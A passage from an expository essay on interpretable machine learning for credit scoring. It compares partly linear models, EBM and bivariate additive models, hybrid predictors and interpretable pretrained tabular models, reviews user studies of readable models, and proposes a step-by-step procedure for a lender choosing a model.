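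An average for the whole model is no substitute for these records. Suppose the two parts are uncorrelated and normally distributed, the lender approves the better half of applicants, and the linear part accounts for a share s of the variance in the scores. The network then reverses the linear part's decision for a fraction of applicants equal to

arctan(√((1 − s)/s)) / π

At s = 92%, that is 9% of applicants. Even at s = 99%, it is 3%.

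The average can also understate how much readable curves could explain. Wang, Yang and colleagues divide the variance that the curves explain by the variance that the whole model explains. On a crime data set with 2,215 records, the result was only 0.235. The curves taken from the whole model left 77.8% of the variance unexplained, but an additive model trained alone left only 9.1%, close to the whole model's 7.7%. The trees had apparently absorbed a pattern that curves could have represented, so an analyst should correct the curves before calculating any such share.

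### Models that show every component

An analyst can represent interactions without a network by adding a chart for each pair of attributes, showing how much each combination of values adds to the score. The lender's five attributes form 10 pairs, so five curves and 10 charts would display the entire model. A network added to this model could contribute only interactions among three or more attributes. The bank's 48 attributes form 1,128 pairs, so an analyst would have to choose which ones to chart.

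The explainable boosting machine (EBM) builds such curves and charts out of boosted trees. Billa and colleagues compared it with other readable models on 216 real data sets. They tested nine methods on the 137 data sets with numerical outcomes and seven on the 79 with yes-or-no outcomes, with four methods appearing in both groups. EBM ranked first on numerical outcomes. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, was close behind and did especially well on small samples, while plain linear models did poorly.

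On yes-or-no outcomes, EBM had a slight lead. Naive Bayes, a simple probability model, did badly, and the other methods' results overlapped too much to rank them. Billa and colleagues also couldn't predict which method would win from a data set's size, balance or other features. Loan default is a yes-or-no outcome, so the lender can't assume that a more elaborate readable model will beat logistic regression and has to try several. The study includes no black box, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by choosing a readable model.

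In *BAM*, Koike (2026) argues that EBM's charts have such irregular contours and sharp jumps that practitioners cannot check them against what they know. In Koike's bivariate additive model (BAM), every chart is a single smooth hill or valley, and training selects the pair of attributes for each one. Koike tested a version with 15 charts using five-fold cross-validation. The first three rows show root-mean-square errors, so lower is better; the rest show AUCs.

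| | Linear | EBM, curves only | BAM | EBM, curves and pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals | 141.9 | 99.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 |
| California house prices | 0.728 | 0.550 | 0.589 | 0.462 |
| Wine quality | 0.755 | 0.698 | 0.721 | 0.667 |
| Titanic survival | 0.855 | 0.857 | 0.869 | 0.865 |
| High income | 0.907 | 0.928 | 0.912 | 0.929 |
| Diabetes | 0.825 | 0.829 | 0.824 | 0.831 |

Pairs halve EBM's error on bicycle rentals, and BAM achieves much of that gain with far fewer charts. Pairs make very little difference for the three yes-or-no outcomes. Koike ran the rival models at or near their default settings, so tuning might change some of the smaller differences.

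For one Titanic passenger, a BAM with three charts gave contributions of 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097. With the constant of −0.010, they add up to −1.92, which corresponds to a 13% chance of survival. A reader can check the whole sum and see that the second chart accounts for the result. A reader cannot do the same for the refused applicant in the partly linear model, because the largest contribution after the constant came from the network.

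### Explaining some cases completely

A hybrid predictor divides the applicants between a readable model and a black box, whereas a partly linear model divides each applicant's score between a linear part and a network. The lender might approve anyone whose risk on the card is below 5%, refuse anyone above 20% and send the rest to a network. Applicants at either end would get a complete explanation, but those sent to the network would get none. *Hybrid Predictive Model* (Wang and Lin, 2019) calls the share of cases that the readable model handles "transparency". Plotting accuracy against transparency gives a frontier from the black box alone, at a transparency of 0, to the readable model alone, at 1.

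Schwartz and colleagues trace this frontier with decision trees. A tree uses a series of questions to sort cases into groups. It then either assigns a group its most common outcome or sends the group to the black box, and the analyst sets a penalty for each case sent there. Suppose a group contains 100 loans, of which the tree would misjudge 15 and the black box eight. With a penalty of 0.05 per loan, the black box's total is 8 + 5 = 13, below the tree's 15, so the group goes to the black box. With a penalty of 0.1, the total is 18, so the tree assigns the outcome.

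On 15 data sets, the most thorough search method averaged 86.1% accuracy when the tree had to handle at least a quarter of the cases, 85.4% at half and 84.1% at three-quarters. Tripling the minimum share of cases that the tree explains therefore lowered average accuracy by two percentage points. A much quicker method, which grows an ordinary tree and then decides which groups to send on, did almost as well.

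Another experiment involved identifying 200 species of bird from photographs. The tree used 112 features that a person can recognize. With the tree handling 57% of the images, the combined system was as accurate as a model that fed such features into a network with about 60,000 parameters. The explanation covers only the steps after the features are detected, because another network has to detect them in the photograph.

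When the tree handles a case, its explanation fully determines the outcome, so everyone who gives the same answers gets the same decision. A partly linear model doesn't guarantee this, because two applicants with identical linear scores can receive different decisions, but its linear score partly explains every decision. The cases that a hybrid sends to the black box are likely to include many borderline ones, and a lender that owes a reason to everyone it refuses would need another way to explain those.

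### Pretrained models with a readable last step

Some recent pretrained models end in a calculation that a person can inspect. In *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026) fit one linear rule to TabICLv2's predictions across the whole table. For each new case, they find the past cases that TabICLv2 represents as most similar and fit a second linear rule to the first rule's errors on those cases. The two rules together make the prediction. Over 386 evaluations, this method scored 1.1 percentage points below TabICLv2 and beat CatBoost in 266 of them.

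Every applicant would get an exact list of contributions that add up to the score. But the coefficients change from one applicant to the next, so the lender could not print them on a card. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the list does not explain how the attributes affected the choice of similar cases or the fitted coefficients. The starting value also varies between applicants, so a high one could lead to a refusal even if every attribute on the list counted in the applicant's favor, much as the network reversed the decision in the earlier example.

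Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, use past cases to explain predictions. Like TabPFN-3, their model predicts a weighted average of past outcomes, but in one version the weights depend only on how close each past case lies to the new one in a space the network has learned. They use perplexity to measure how widely the weight is spread; it is 20 if 20 past loans share the weight equally. The officer could pull out those 20 files, see that five of the borrowers defaulted, and understand where a predicted risk of 25% came from. The model performed about as well as other pretrained models on 55 data sets. The officer still wouldn't know why the model treats those 20 borrowers as similar to the applicant, and probably couldn't show the applicant those files.

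Miftachov and colleagues also describe GAMformer, a pretrained model from 2024 that estimates a curve for each attribute in a single pass. It comes closest to what is needed for decision aiding, though it does not model interactions between attributes.

### Whether readability has to cost accuracy

Partly linear models and hybrid predictors make sense only if a fully interpretable model would predict worse. In a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Cynthia Rudin argued that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of trying to explain black boxes. An explanation added afterward only approximates the black box, and it misleads people wherever the approximation fails. If it never failed, it would be an interpretable model that could replace the black box. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support*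 (2026) credits Rudin with the view that interpretable models can compete with black boxes on tabular data, but not on images or text.

A black box sometimes predicts better than an interpretable model. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box reached an AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an additive model with spline curves. The paper also turns explanations into predictors to measure how much of the black box's accuracy they preserve. The loss was small, which favors keeping the black box and explaining it, but a small average loss does not guarantee that the explanation for a particular applicant is faithful.

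Wang, Yang and colleagues report examples on both sides. The table gives the share of variance that each model left unexplained, with XGBoost as the black box.

| | Additive curves | EBM with pairs | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.091 | 0.268 | 0.143 |
| Power grid stability | 0.217 | 0.059 | 0.046 |
| Protein structure | 0.681 | 0.495 | 0.361 |

On the crime data, the additive curves predict better than the black box. On grid stability they predict much worse, but adding charts of input pairs closes most of the gap. On protein structure a large gap remains even with pairs. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites similarly mixed evidence. In 16 classification tasks from drug research, opaque models were only slightly more accurate than readable ones, and a study of public policy found no direct trade-off between accuracy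 and interpretability.

Rudin claims that a readable model of similar accuracy often exists, so beating one additive model doesn't refute her. But a lender can't use a readable model that nobody has found. On loan data, TabPFN-3's AUC is on average about 0.05 higher than logistic regression's. That gap is a reason to look beyond the logistic scorecard, but not yet a reason to give up on readable models, because an additive model with pairwise interactions might recover some of it.

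### What people do with a readable model

A readable model improves decisions only if people use what they can see. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear regression. Participants saw either the model's coefficients or a black box, and the model used either two attributes or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and essentially the same predictions, so only the presentation differed.

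In the first experiment, people who saw the two-attribute model with its coefficients were the best at guessing what their model would predict. They also reported slightly more confidence in their model than people who saw the eight-attribute black box. But they did not follow its predictions more closely, although doing so would have made their estimates more accurate.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced this apartment far too high. People who could see the coefficients corrected the price less than people who saw a black box, even though the coefficients could have helped them spot the problem. A second experiment, with prices closer to the national median, gave the same result.

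The later experiments suggest that participants had too much to look at. In the third, people estimated every price themselves before seeing the model, and those who then saw its coefficients corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note flagging unusual apartments almost eliminated the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients. A lender could apply both findings by having officers record their own opinion first and flagging applicants with unusual combinations of attributes. The participants were recruited online from the general public, so experienced loan officers might behave differently.

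Explanations added afterward have mixed effects too. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyzes two experiments in which people judged texts with an AI model's help. All three kinds of explanation helped people detect deceptive texts. Explanations hardly helped people judge whether a text was positive or negative, because they added little to what people could already tell.

Wang, Yang and colleagues asked 57 people, mostly in their twenties, how easy several models were to understand. They rated a model with six readable contributions and a black box supplying 10% of the prediction almost as easy to understand as a linear model with seven attributes, and easier than one with 14. Ratings fell when the black box supplied 40%, and some participants called that model vague and less trustworthy. These results favor a partly linear model whose network supplies only a small share of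 the prediction. But the participants only gave opinions, and in the apartment experiments greater confidence in a model did not lead to better decisions. None of these studies tested whether people make better decisions with a partly linear model than with the alternatives.

### Choosing a model with the decision maker

Guo and colleagues use their cut-offs for α, 0.1 and 0.9, in a procedure where the decision maker accepts the model or asks for changes after each round of training. This gives the decision maker real influence over the model, which few selection procedures do.

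The cut-offs are a poor basis for deciding which model to offer, partly because rescaling either part can change α. They also don't show how much performance the mix loses. On the university data with cubic curves, α was 0.44 and the network's AUC was 0.05 higher than the mix's. On the depression data, α was 0.39 and the two models performed equally well. The procedure would recommend the mix in both cases, and the decision maker would not learn that the more readable model performed worse only on the university data.

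Guo and colleagues also suggest asking the decision maker whether to drop an attribute whose curve is close to zero everywhere. When the model combines these curves with a neural network, the network may still depend heavily on that attribute, so the analyst should first shuffle its values among the held-out cases and check whether the predictions get worse.

A more defensible procedure would compare predictions directly:

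1. Before training anything, the lender states what it would pay for a readable model. If a network would prevent three more defaults per 1,000 loans, at $4,000 each, choosing the readable model costs $12 a loan. The lender can compare this with the cost of disputed refusals.
2. The analyst sets aside test data, keeps all of a borrower's loans on the same side of the split, and leaves the test data alone until the end.
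3. The analyst trains logistic regression, additive curves, curves with pairs, a partly linear model, a network and a pretrained model. All the candidates use the same validation data and get an equal chance to be tuned.
4. The lender picks the most readable candidate whose validation results fall short of the best by no more than the stated price.
5. If that is the partly linear model, the analyst corrects its coefficients and counts how often the network reverses a decision. Loan officers then try it on past cases, including some that it got wrong.
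6. The analyst uses the test data once and reports the result with a margin of error. If the lender changes the model afterward, it needs new test data.

Under this procedure, the lender chooses the mix only if it outperforms curves with pairs by more than the stated margin, because the lender could read the curves-with-pairs model in full.

Three thousand loans may be too few to show which of two similar models is better. With 60 defaults among 600 test loans, an AUC of 0.74 has a standard error of about 0.04. Comparing two models on the same loans is more precise, because they tend to make errors on the same applicants, but a difference of 0.01 could still easily be due to chance. Repeated cross-validation on the other 2,400 loans would reduce the uncertainty somewhat. If the uncertainty is still larger than the stated loss in AUC from using the more readable model, the lender can reasonably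 choose that model.
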